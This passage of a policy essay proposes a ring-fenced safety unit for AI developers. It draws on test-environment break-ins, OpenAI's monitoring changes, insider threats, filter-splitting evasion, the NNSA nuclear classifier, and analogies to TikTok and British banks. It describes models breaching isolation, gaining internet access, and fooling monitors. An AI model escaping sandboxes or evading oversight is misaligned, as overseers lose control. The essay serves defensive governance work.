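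Anthropic's three break-ins also began in a badly isolated test environment, which an outside partner had misconfigured. Two companies with large security budgets thus made similar mistakes.

A ring-fenced unit that ran the same tests in the same environments would have had the same break-ins, however carefully it vetted its staff. A unit could make matters worse by gathering the most capable models, with their safeguards off, on one badly isolated network.

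A unit could add someone whose job is to look for flaws in the isolation. Before each dangerous test, people who did not build the environment could try to break out of it, with help from the strongest model they can safely use. The test would not start until they had failed. An outside partner that wanted to borrow a model would have to let the unit test its environment in the same way. This is a proposal, and even a determined attempt could miss a flaw that the model under test later finds.

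### The conditions that followed

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the work case by case. Some resumed under new controls, and some needed further changes first. The company now requires stronger sandboxes (sealed spaces for running untrusted code). It also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one program or service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

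A second round followed when OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls. Eleven days after that post, a significant amount of work was still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run did not restart until 28 August.

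The incident also showed that OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated on internal deployment and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A unit would have to find that computing power in its own allocation unless the charter required the parent to provide it.

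OpenAI's conditions for outside testers were weaker. It said in August that it would give them "recommended security controls" for the riskier tests. A recommendation seems too little after what happened to Anthropic, and a developer could withhold a model until the tester adopted the controls.

These pauses count somewhat against the need for a ring-fenced unit, because OpenAI stopped valuable work without one. But it did so after a public break-in, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart, even though it wanted the work finished. The new conditions also didn't close every gap, since the model that got limited internet access through a fault in the network settings did so in September, weeks after OpenAI announced them.

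### Who guards the guards

An effective perimeter gives a few people a great deal of power. Before the invented developer created its unit, a dishonest engineer might have gained access to one model. Now a dishonest custodian can access the unsafeguarded versions, the worst-case versions and the test answers, and knows where the decoys are. If unit staff approve each other's requests and review their own logs, a few of them working together could get around most of the controls described so far.

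The unit should therefore send its logs to a system that its own staff cannot alter. The people who review the logs should work outside the unit and have no access to the models. They would see that someone had copied a file at three in the morning, but not what was in it. Copying full weights should also require approval from someone outside the unit, as RAND suggests. This is compatible with the unit's independence as long as the outsider can block a copy but not order one. If the head of information security could order a copy, the parent could use that power to obtain the weights.

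Security measures should cover executives too. At SL4, RAND recommends that a company vet its investors and other people in positions of influence. The access list should exclude the chief executive and the board, since they have no everyday need to handle weights. If a superior quietly asks a custodian for a copy, the custodian can then point to the list, and the request should go in the log.

Someone also has to check that the perimeter exists as described. The draft standard borrows the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, but it lets the company's chief security officer certify the company's rooms. A unit that certified its own perimeter would have the same weakness. Some developers have begun to admit outside assessors, who could check the perimeter instead if they can inspect the machines as well as the paperwork.

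AI models will do some of the unit's security work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its own security work soon, including defending against other models. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that works against its developer as a kind of insider threat, but leave measures aimed specifically at it to later versions of the standard. If the unit uses one copy of a model to watch another, the same trick may fool both. A different model, even a somewhat weaker one, would be a better choice, with people checking a sample of what it lets through.

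Copying weights or starting a dangerous test should need two people. For copying, one of them should come from outside the unit. Any single person or monitor should be able to stop either action, so the unit would lose some working hours to false alarms.

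## What crosses the boundary

The unit has to let some things through its perimeter every day. The research department must send it models to test, and the testers must describe any faults they find so that the department can fix them. A boundary transfer is any model, result, person or instruction that passes between the unit and its parent. Copying the weights is the most obvious kind, but colleagues can also reveal a secret in a chat message.

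### What each side needs

At the invented developer, the unit should receive checkpoints during training, because the sales department may have promised the model to customers by the time training ends. The unit also needs the training records, so that testers know what text the model learned from, what the researchers filtered out and what odd behaviour they noticed. The developer should tell the head of the unit before it starts a large training run or signs a contract that promises looser filters. If the head objects, the chief executive and the board committee should have to hear the objection before they decide.

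Access to models is probably the hardest of these to obtain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that an international AI safety research project could struggle to get adequate access to models. A unit inside the company is better placed, but managers can still send it an old checkpoint, or the right one two days before the launch. The charter should make delivery the parent's duty and set a deadline for each item.

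In return, the parent needs a verdict on whether it can use or sell each model, to whom and with which filters. It also needs things it can build with, such as a detector for dangerous requests or a version of the model without its virology module.

Reasons are harder to send. If the unit reports only that a model is too dangerous, the engineers do not know what to change. Suppose it tells them that the model gives sound advice on one step in growing a virus, and that the filter misses the question when a user splits it into parts. The engineers can fix the filter, but everyone who reads the message learns which step the model can help with and how to get past the filter. The unit could write two versions of the finding, keep the full one inside, and send out one that describes the type of question the filter misses, with harmless examples.

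### A request for an unsafeguarded model

Suppose the invented developer's product team is building an assistant for hospitals. The model keeps refusing ordinary questions about infectious disease, so the team asks the unit to lend it, for a month, the version without refusal training. The team wants to know how many useful answers the refusals prevent.

The unit could refuse a team's request. If it does, it should give a reason and tell the team how to appeal. Otherwise, the team may ask a friend in the unit for a favour.

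A substitute would be better. The unit could give a few named people the ordinary model with its biology filters loosened, through an interface that logs every question. Anthropic already does something similar for some of its users. The team may also be wrong about needing the unsafeguarded version. When Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models on a long virology task in 2025, the finished models scored higher than the helpful-only ones. On a second task, though, Claude Sonnet 4 refused some of the work, and the testers used a helpful-only version for that portion. The unit should try a substitute on a sample of the team's questions before recommending it.

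The unit could also run the test itself. The team sends 500 questions from hospital staff, and the unit puts them to both versions of the model. Suppose the ordinary version refuses 60, and the unsafeguarded version answers 45 of those correctly and harmlessly. The unit reports these totals but keeps the answers inside. The team can then work out that refusals block useful answers to 45 of the 500 questions, or 9%, without seeing the answers.

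Even if the unit reports only totals, the team could work out the result for a single question by sending the same list again without that question and comparing the two reports. The unit should therefore limit how often anyone can repeat a test.

A result also needs enough context for people to act on it. Anthropic published a good example in 2025, from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's analysis put the added risk as significant at a ratio of 5 and acceptable at ratios up to 2.8. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic would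 not rule out needing stricter safeguards. Readers get the scores, the thresholds and the company's judgement without seeing any of the plans.

### Foreign-owned companies with American secrets

US law already has a way for a company to keep secrets from its owner. Some contractors that do classified government work belong to foreign firms. *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers foreign interests with enough power over a company's management or operations to cause unauthorised access to classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract. Such a company cannot get the facility clearance it needs for classified work until it has effective measures against that influence, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

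The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees these measures. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes several, which vary with how much control the owner has. When a foreign firm effectively owns the contractor, the main choice is between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement.

Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps its votes and has one or two directors on the contractor's board. These directors help run the business but have no security clearance and may not see classified information. Three outside directors, all cleared US citizens, monitor the owner's decisions. Before the contractor can see the most sensitive material, such as top secret information, the government may have to decide that access would not harm national security.

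A proxy agreement transfers the owner's votes to three cleared US citizens who had no previous involvement with either company. These proxy holders sit on the board and need the owner's approval for only five things: selling a substantial part of the business, pledging its stock as security, merging or reorganising it, dissolving it, and filing for bankruptcy. The contractor must be able to survive as a business without its owner, but it faces no extra limits on the secrets it can handle. A voting trust is almost identical, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), proxy agreements and voting trusts negate foreign control, while special security agreements only mitigate it.

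Both kinds of agreement require a government security committee, made up of the board's cleared members other than the owner's representatives. It oversees classified and export-controlled work, with advice from a security officer and a technology control officer. The committee decides how much notice the owner's staff must give before visiting, and a proxy agreement allows no routine business visits. An electronic communications plan covers email, telephone calls, video meetings and faxes between the two companies. DCSA reviews compliance every year, and the agreement expires after five years.

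An AI developer could borrow much of this. The charter described earlier lists the orders that the unit may refuse, while a proxy agreement lists the few decisions that the owner keeps. The proxy agreement is safer for the unit, because any decision nobody thought of belongs to the unit by default. A developer would probably find the special security agreement easier to accept, since its own directors would still have a say in the unit's business. Either way, the unit should have a committee that controls visits and a written plan for electronic communication.

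The comparison is weaker for the secrets themselves. A contractor's foreign owner can make money from classified work without seeing it, and the secrets usually come from the government. An AI developer makes the dangerous model itself, and its researchers may know a lot about it before the unit takes custody. The government can also withhold clearance from a contractor that breaks the rules, while a developer that ignores its own charter may face no penalty. These agreements show that the rules can be written down, but not that staff follow them. TikTok's attempt at something similar gives some evidence about whether staff do.

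### TikTok's US data security unit

TikTok, the video app, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. US officials feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. TikTok denied both accusations. As part of an effort called Project Texas, it set up a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to limit ByteDance's access. *TikTok’s effort to wall off U.S. user data* (Sternlicht, 2024) put the cost at $1.5 billion.

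The federal appeals court ruling *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (D.C. Circuit, 2024) describes the design TikTok offered the government in August 2022. The government would approve the unit's key managers. Oracle, an American cloud company, would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code. Under the plan, "protected" data, such as passwords and other personal details, could go to ByteDance only under limited-access protocols. "Public" data could go freely, as could "excepted" data, which included certain agreed fields and encrypted phone numbers. The government never accepted the plan, but TikTok voluntarily adopted parts of it.

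The unit's reporting line was a problem from early on. While TikTok was still setting it up, BuzzFeed News' *Inside Project Texas, TikTok’s Big Answer To US Lawmakers’ China Fears* reported that the unit's staff answered to American middle managers, who answered to a ByteDance executive in China.

Two former employees told Sternlicht how data left the unit. The unit had its own version of Lark, the company's chat system, running in an Oracle data centre in the United States. Colleagues elsewhere in TikTok could not use it, so the unit's staff rarely used it and instead shared a version that ByteDance controlled. Employees routinely shared user data on internal systems of this kind while testing products and fixing faults. One of the former employees, Patrick Spaulding Ryan, had led TikTok's security compliance until June 2022. The other left in early 2023 and spoke anonymously.

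The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2024 that informal sharing had continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Chinese parent company still accessing US TikTok user data and tweaking algorithm*, which summarised the report, staff could at first send data outside the project only in aggregate and only if the app needed it, and could not save it on their own computers. This made it hard to keep up with their work. The rules were informally relaxed in spring 2023, and one employee described the protections as a "wink and a nod". Social Media Today quoted the Journal's finding that managers sometimes told workers to share data with colleagues at ByteDance. Fortune (2024) reported in July that the Justice Department had alleged in a court filing that employees sent sensitive data about US users through Lark, and that the data ended up on servers in China.

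TikTok called Sternlicht's reporting inaccurate and blamed anonymous sources with an agenda. In reply to the Journal, a spokesperson cited supervision by Oracle's employees and said Oracle had full access to the source code and algorithm. TikTok was less clear about when it finished the separation. Its policy team said the secure environment was complete in January 2023, but a spokesperson said in May of that year that the company was still moving data. In 2024 another spokesperson told Sternlicht that the infrastructure had been ready in January 2023 and that TikTok was still isolating the data inside it.

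Some of the leaks may therefore have happened because the fence was unfinished. Much of the evidence also comes from former staff and from a government that was fighting TikTok in court. Sternlicht found no evidence that Chinese officials had used the data to spy on Americans. But the accounts agree on how the data moved, and it is easy to believe that people moved it because they had work to do with colleagues on the other side and the approved tools got in the way.

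The unit at the invented developer would face the same temptation whenever a tester wanted to show an engineer a strange answer. It should run its own channel that engineers can join, and have someone on duty who can clear a message in minutes, because if clearance takes a week, the tester will paste the answer into the company chat. A manager who relaxes a transfer rule should have to do it in writing, with a copy to the board committee.

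### Changing the owner

The government rejected TikTok's plan mainly because some data would still go to China and ByteDance's executives would still direct the US business. Officials also doubted that they could monitor compliance, and predicted that the unit's staff "would not resist demands to comply" with ByteDance's wishes. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the law. The judges deferred to the government's judgement about the unit's independence, so their ruling does not establish that the unit would have failed.

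In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that handed the unit's work to a joint venture. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, reports that ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15% each. He finds that the venture largely followed Project Texas, differing mainly in ownership.

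ByteDance still has a lot of influence. It owns the recommendation algorithm, which the venture licenses and retrains on American data. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the licence fee could reach half of the venture's US profits. TikTok's global business also keeps advertising and e-commerce in the United States. Its chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the venture's seven board seats, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Bloomberg's *TikTok’s New CEO Brings Hollywood Connections, ByteDance Loyalty* (2026) reported that the venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, was Chew's longtime deputy. Presser and the security chief, Will Farrell, had worked in the old data security unit, according to Silver Lake. Oracle audits compliance with the security terms.

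ByteDance's remaining stake is so small that the venture is no longer a ring-fenced unit. An AI developer could sell most of its own unit in the same way, but it would then have much less power to give the unit orders. The unit would still depend on the developer for every new model, as the venture depends on ByteDance for its algorithm.

### How the NNSA tested Claude

Developers have unusual difficulty testing what a model knows about nuclear weapon design, because a tester has to know the right answers to judge the model's, and the right answers are often classified. Anthropic said in 2025 that it ran no tests of its own in this area and relied on the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency.

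The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, in what Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* described as a top secret environment. Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before. The agency's experts tried to get dangerous information out of the model and, later, its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic does not publish the results and has not seen all of them, because the NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance".

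After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that, by Anthropic's account, help to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

Anthropic and the NNSA then had to check the classifier without exchanging secrets or customers' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA said whether the labels were right, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of generated prompts at more than 300.

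In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that most of the prompts were worrying. If h is the share of worrying prompts, the only errors are the 5.2% of them that the classifier missed:

1 − 0.052 × h = 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

That leaves about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have roughly a one in eleven chance of passing all 80 without an error. In real use, almost every conversation about nuclear matters is harmless, so small error rates matter. If 10 out of 100,000 such conversations were dangerous, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 correct ones.

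The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. An AI system then summarised several flagged conversations together, and this step correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

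Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, with a background in nuclear safety, called the project "security theater". She argued that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. A model might still help by combining physics from public sources. The NNSA's results could help settle the question, but outsiders cannot read them.

### Using a verdict that the parent cannot inspect

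Anthropic could check whether its classifier agreed with the NNSA, but not whether the NNSA was right. The invented developer's research department would have the same problem with the developer's ring-fenced unit. Secrecy is only one cause of this problem. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, partly because the results depended on the company's internal testing frameworks.

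The parent can still test the unit's consistency. The board committee could give the testers two checkpoints saved a few minutes apart, without telling them the two are nearly identical, and see whether the verdicts match. It could also include an older model whose abilities are well known, again without telling them. These checks would expose careless testing, but not a mistake that the testers make every time. To find that kind of mistake, the committee needs someone who can enter the unit, read the evidence and report whether the verdict follows from it. That person should not work for the team whose model the unit is testing.

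A useful verdict would state what the model lets a person do that they could not do before, how sure the testers are, and what change to the model would alter their conclusion. The engineers can then make that change and send the model back for testing. But after several attempts, they may produce a model that passes the tests without being any safer, so the unit should reserve some tests for the final round.

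### Advice, gates and stops

The effect of a unit's verdict depends on the unit's authority. An advisory unit gives the parent its opinion, and the parent decides. At a release gate, work may not continue until a named body approves it. A unit with stop authority can halt training, testing or deployment without the consent of the people running the work.

| Power | If the unit does nothing | If the parent disagrees | If the parent withholds a model |
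|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Work continues | The parent goes ahead, and the unit records its objection | The unit can only complain |
| Release gate | Work waits | The parent has to persuade the unit or win an appeal | The model stays behind the gate, but the parent can use it wherever the gate does not apply |
| Stop authority | Work continues | Work stays halted until the parent wins an appeal | The unit cannot stop what it does not know about |

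OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is only advisory, since the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. Advice can still influence a decision if the board sees it before the launch and the company must explain any disagreement in writing. Advice suits early research, where a wrong decision does little harm and staff can reverse it.

A gate requires the parent to make its case before a launch. Managers who dislike the gate will try to avoid it, perhaps by calling a launch a "preview" or a new model an update. The charter should therefore specify that new weights, looser filters, more powerful tools and new groups of users all have to pass the gate. TikTok's plan shows why the list has to be broad. Its data security unit and Oracle reviewed changes that ByteDance's engineers made to the platform, in a process somewhat like a gate. The government doubted that Oracle could review the code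 adequately, and argued that even a perfect review would miss influence exerted through the app's commercial features. A gate that covered only model weights would similarly miss a dangerous change to the filters around them.

A gate on sales gives the parent company a reason to hand over any model it wants to sell, but not models it plans to use only internally, so internal use needs its own gate. Any gate can also delay harmless work.

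Stop authority lets the unit act on problems that arise after approval, but only if it can see them. TikTok offered the government a "kill switch", the company's term for the power to order a temporary shutdown in the United States if TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data. TikTok considered this power extraordinary for such an agreement. The government objected that it could not order a shutdown based on its own assessment of the danger, and that it could not monitor TikTok well enough. The invented unit would need its own view of the company's machines, including the scheduling records and a list of every model in use. An unreported large training run would then show up as thousands of busy chips.

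The unit should also be able to stop part of a system. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for everyone because of an order that concerned only foreign nationals, though Simula noted that these included the company's own employees. A unit that could suspend one customer, one tool or one training job would have less reason to hesitate to act.

If the chief executive disagrees with a stop, the work should stay halted while the board committee hears the appeal. To prevent the unit from abusing this, the charter could make a stop lapse after three days unless the head of the unit has given the committee written reasons. The committee should then have to rule within a few more days, and the chief executive should not have a vote.

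## What separation costs

When a ring-fenced unit stops a training run for three days, everyone in the company can see the disruption. Most of the other burdens the unit creates are harder to see because they are small and fall on people outside it. For example, an engineer waits a week for an answer, or repeats an experiment that the unit finished last year. If the developer does not measure these burdens, it will hear about them mainly from managers who want the unit closed.

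### Waiting at the gate

Suppose the invented developer's release gate can review 10 requests a week. A standard result from the mathematics of queues gives the average delay:

average time from request to answer = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The average number of requests at the gate, including the one under review, is arrivals ÷ (capacity − arrivals). With eight requests arriving each week and capacity for ten, this is 8 ÷ 2, or four. Since eight requests pass through each week, each spends an average of half a week there.

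| Requests a week | Average time to an answer | Share of the time the gate is idle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 working day | 50% |
| 8 | Half a week | 20% |
| 9 | 1 week | 10% |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 5% |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 1% |

A 19% increase in requests, from 8 to 9.5 a week, makes the delay four times as long. The review itself still takes half a day on average, so at 9.5 requests a week a team spends nine and a half of the ten working days of delay waiting for the review to start. Idle time at the gate can't be used later, so when several requests arrive together, a gate that is nearly always busy takes a long time to clear the backlog.

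The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that some reviews take much longer than others, and that the gate takes requests in order. If every review took the same time, the wait before a review would be half as long. But real requests do not arrive at random, because several teams often aim for the same launch date.

Suppose 14 requests a week arrive for three weeks before a big launch. The gate clears 10 a week, so the backlog grows by 12. If demand then falls back to eight a week, the backlog shrinks by only two a week, and clearing those 12 takes six weeks. The backlog also delays requests from teams that had nothing to do with the launch.

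With capacity for 12 requests a week, the same rush would leave a backlog of six, which the gate would clear in a week and a half. In ordinary weeks the average delay would fall from half a week to a quarter. The unit would need a fifth more reviewers and test machines, and the gate would be idle a third of the time. A finance department will see that idle time as waste. The reviewers can fill it with research they can put down at short notice, but the unit will lose the spare capacity if it starts to promise results from that research.

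Reducing the number of requests may take fewer resources. If three of the 9.5 weekly requests closely resemble ones the unit has already approved, the unit could give standing permission for that type of request and check a sample afterwards. The remaining 6.5 would get an answer in about a day and a half on average. Teams would then have a reason to describe unusual requests as routine, so the sample has to be large enough to catch misdescribed requests.

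The unit should publish internally, every month, the average delay and the delay for the slowest tenth of requests. It should also compare its approval rate in busy and quiet weeks, because tired reviewers can shorten a queue by looking less carefully. If approvals rise whenever the queue is long, the backlog is making decisions worse.

### Doing the same work twice

A unit that cannot rely on the parent's lawyers, recruiters and network engineers has to employ its own. Small teams are also less efficient, since a unit of 60 may need a lawyer but not have a full week's work for one. The developer should count only the extra cost of separation. If 12 of the unit's staff do support work that the parent could have done by hiring four more people, the duplication costs eight salaries.

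Duplication costs much more when the parent's offices also keep approving everything, as the Energy Department's did with the NNSA. The best cost figures come from British banks.

In 2011, after the financial crisis, the Independent Commission on Banking recommended that large British banks separate everyday banking from investment banking, so that losses on financial markets would not cut households and small businesses off from their accounts. Parliament made this law in 2013, and it took full effect in January 2019. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) explains that banks with more than £25 billion of retail deposits had to move their core retail business into a separate entity, the ring-fenced bank. Five groups now have one: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

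A ring-fenced bank takes deposits, makes payments and provides overdrafts. It generally cannot trade investments on its own account or lend to other financial institutions, and it must deal with the rest of its group as it would with an unrelated company. At least half its board, not counting the chair, must be independent. The bank still belongs to the group, and its regulator expects it to obey the parent unless an instruction could lead it to break the ring-fencing rules. That exception is close to the proposed list of orders that an AI developer's charter would let its ring-fenced unit refuse.

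The government appointed the Independent Panel on Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading (2022), led by Keith Skeoch, to carry out the review that the law required. The banks told the panel that setting up the ring fence had cost them about £2.9 billion in total, near the top of the Treasury's 2014 forecast of £0.5 billion to £3 billion. They put the continuing cost at £1.5 billion a year, below the forecast of £1.8 billion to £3.9 billion. According to Retail Banker International, the commission's 2011 estimate was £4 billion to £7 billion, but that covered wider reforms, including higher capital requirements.

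Running separate operations accounted for only a third of the £1.5 billion. The other £1 billion included lost profits from business the banks had to turn away, limits on how they could use their capital, and less efficient hedging (trades that offset a risk). An AI developer that counted only the unit's salaries and machines could miss most of the cost. The panel warned that the figures were only indicative, because the banks had treated some costs as ordinary business and others were a matter of opinion.

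Nobody has directly measured how much duplication ring-fencing banks causes. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the banks, wants to scrap its rules on shared services. These rules stop a ring-fenced bank from regularly using services from the rest of its group, unless the provider is another firm inside the fence or a company that only provides such services. According to the PRA's *CP10/26* (2026), for example, junior lawyers cannot work on both sides of the fence, and a ring-fenced bank cannot use the group's market risk experts.

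The banks gave the regulator no figures for what this costs, so the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026) attributes to these rules 5% to 10% of older estimates of the whole regime's operating costs. It puts the saving at £28 million to £170 million a year, probably towards the lower end. Even £170 million is only 0.7% of the ring-fenced banks' 2025 administrative expenses of £24.7 billion. But a bank can spread the cost of a second personnel department over thousands of staff, while the invented unit would have to spread it over 60.

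### What the banks' ring fence achieved

The panel concluded that British retail banking was safer than before the crisis, partly because of ring-fencing. The ring-fenced banks had plenty of capital and cash, and regulators found them easier to supervise. If the investment bank in a group failed, the authorities could separate the retail bank more easily. The panel also found no evidence of banks "tunnelling under" the fence, whereas former employees described this happening at TikTok. A British bank that breaks the rules can ultimately lose its licence, which may explain much of the difference.

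Many of the benefits were narrower than the commission had hoped. Ring-fencing had not made the simpler banks any more resilient. The panel credited the progress on banks that were "too big to fail" to the resolution regime, separate powers that let the Bank of England manage a bank's failure while keeping its essential services running. Regulators had also come to regard some of the investment and corporate banking outside the fence as essential. Banks outside the fence were more likely to run short of cash in a crisis, and lending by those inside was more concentrated in British mortgages.

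The evidence covers only about three years, during which the pandemic and Brexit also affected the banks. The panel advised keeping the ring fence for now. In the longer term, it wanted the authorities to be able to release a bank from it if they could safely wind up that bank without it.

Ring-fencing burdened customers too. A growing company that needs a product its ring-fenced bank cannot sell has to move to the other side of the group or find another bank. Borrowing from the other side may also be more expensive, because research the Treasury cites found that retail deposits were about 0.7 percentage points cheaper for the banks than money from financial markets between 2010 and 2019. A project at an AI developer could face a similar problem if its model becomes dangerous enough to belong in the unit halfway through development. The team would have to hand the model over or move into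 the unit with it, and would lose some colleagues and tools either way.

The government has since loosened the rules once and proposed to loosen them further. In February 2025 it raised the deposit threshold to £35 billion, exempted retail banks that do little trading, and let ring-fenced banks sell a few more products for managing risk. In May 2026 it announced a larger package, including a "New Growth Allowance" that would let ring-fenced banks do some otherwise forbidden business, up to 10% of their credit risk (measured by risk-weighted assets). The Treasury said the allowance could release up to £80 billion of finance. Detailed proposals followed in July, and the Treasury intends to put the final rules before Parliament in 2027. The PRA plans to finalise the end of its shared-services rules the same year.

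Some banks also wanted to move funding across the ring-fence more freely. The government refused, because the two sides would then depend on each other financially, making it harder to keep essential services going if one of them failed. London South East reported that Barclays was the only ring-fenced bank to oppose significant reform of the rules. John Cronin, an analyst at SeaPoint Insights, wanted the government to abolish them.

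This suggests that an AI developer need not duplicate every function for its unit. The PRA thinks that banks can share more services because newer rules require contracts that keep critical services going when part of the group fails. A similar agreement could bar the parent's technicians from withdrawing their help during a dispute. But while the main risk for a bank is that a shared supplier will stop working, an AI unit must also limit what the supplier can see. The unit can safely let the parent process its payroll, as long as the unit decides what people earn. It should not give the parent's network engineers control of the machines that hold the weights.

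The growth allowance would be a poor model for a unit. A bank can limit its losses by limiting its risky business, but a thief may need to copy only one file.

Britain's ring-fencing rules are well protected but also hard to update, because much of the detail is in legislation and even small changes need ministers' and Parliament's time. The government now wants to keep the purpose and basic structure in law and move more of the detail into the regulator's rules. A developer could likewise make the unit's stop authority hard to change while letting the board committee adjust the list of shared services as needed.

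### Knowledge that stays inside

When the unit discovers how a model hides a dangerous ability, the researchers training the next model may never hear of it. They may repeat the work or miss research it would have suggested. Some of this loss is the intended effect of secrecy, but the developer can reduce the rest by choosing carefully how to connect the unit to the company.

*The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004), an article in Harvard Business Review, compared how 15 business units in nine industries organised 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. Seven attempts took place within the ordinary departments. Nine used teams drawn from several departments, which worked inside the company but outside its management hierarchy. Four used independent teams outside both the company's structure and its hierarchy, with little support. In the other 15, a separate unit had its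 own processes, structure and culture, but the company's existing senior managers connected it to the rest of the business. O'Reilly and Tushman call this last design "ambidextrous", and more than 90% of the attempts that used it succeeded.

This suggests that people can work separately without becoming isolated, provided somebody senior is responsible for both sides. But the sample is small, and companies may have given the best design to the projects they cared about most. The study also covered attempts to launch something new, whereas an AI unit sometimes has to delay a launch. A ring fence deliberately weakens the link to senior managers that seems to have helped in these companies, so the board committee would have to do more to connect the unit to the rest of the company.

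How to do that is less clear. A later study of 13 organisations, whose abstract appears on EAPAD's *Charles A. O’Reilly* page, noted that research had not yet identified how senior managers make such designs work. Based on interviews and case studies, it concluded that success depended on a combination of the organisation's design and how its senior team worked.

Evidence about the secrecy itself comes from the Second World War. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could suspend a patent application and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. It issued more than 11,000 of these orders, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, and cancelled nearly all those still in force in November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to study how secrecy had affected later invention.

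He identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Officials had picked out important inventions, which attracted more citations anyway, so he could not simply compare these patents with others. Instead he used differences in how long applications had stayed secret, which was typically years for those from 1940 but only months for those from 1945. He measured how far each year's secret patents differed from other patents in the same field and year, then compared the early years with the later ones.

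Among companies and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference came from citations in other people's patents. Inventors who already knew about a secret invention kept building on it, which suggests that others built on it less because they didn't know about it. The loss was concentrated in inventions from three to four years later and then faded, so researchers seem to have eventually caught up, though three or four years is a very long time in AI.

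Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Companies that had a high share of their applications in a field made secret were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. An AI researcher whose best results are repeatedly moved into the unit might likewise switch to another subject. The orders apparently did limit the spread of the inventions, since new technical words from the secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended.

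Because Gross measures invention by patents, he cannot tell how much the affected companies invented less and how much they just stopped applying for patents. His record of citations begins only in 1947. The orders also delayed companies' patent rights, which an AI unit would not do to the company's own researchers. His results are therefore better evidence that secrecy slows later work than of how much it would slow work at an AI developer.

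Whenever a finding becomes safe to release, the developer can measure part of what it lost by keeping the finding inside the unit. It can ask the research department whether anyone had already repeated the work and how long that took. It should also record how many of the unit's findings other teams use within a year. A low number could mean that the findings are useless or that nobody can read them, so the unit needs to ask which is true.

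### Arriving after the decision

Staff who sit with the research team can object to a plan before anyone has written it down. A ring-fenced unit may not hear about it until it receives a formal notice, after several people have argued for the plan and their manager has promised it to someone. Coordination was part of OpenAI's case for merging safety with research in 2026. The Columbia investigators raised a similar concern when they found that separate safety engineers had too little influence on the shuttle's design.

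Suppose the invented developer trains a model for 100 days, and on day 80 the unit finds that the training data included virology papers it would have excluded. Starting again would waste 80 days of computing power, compared with five if someone from the unit had seen the data on day 5. The developer will probably keep the model and put a filter around it, which is cheaper but won't protect anyone if the weights leak.

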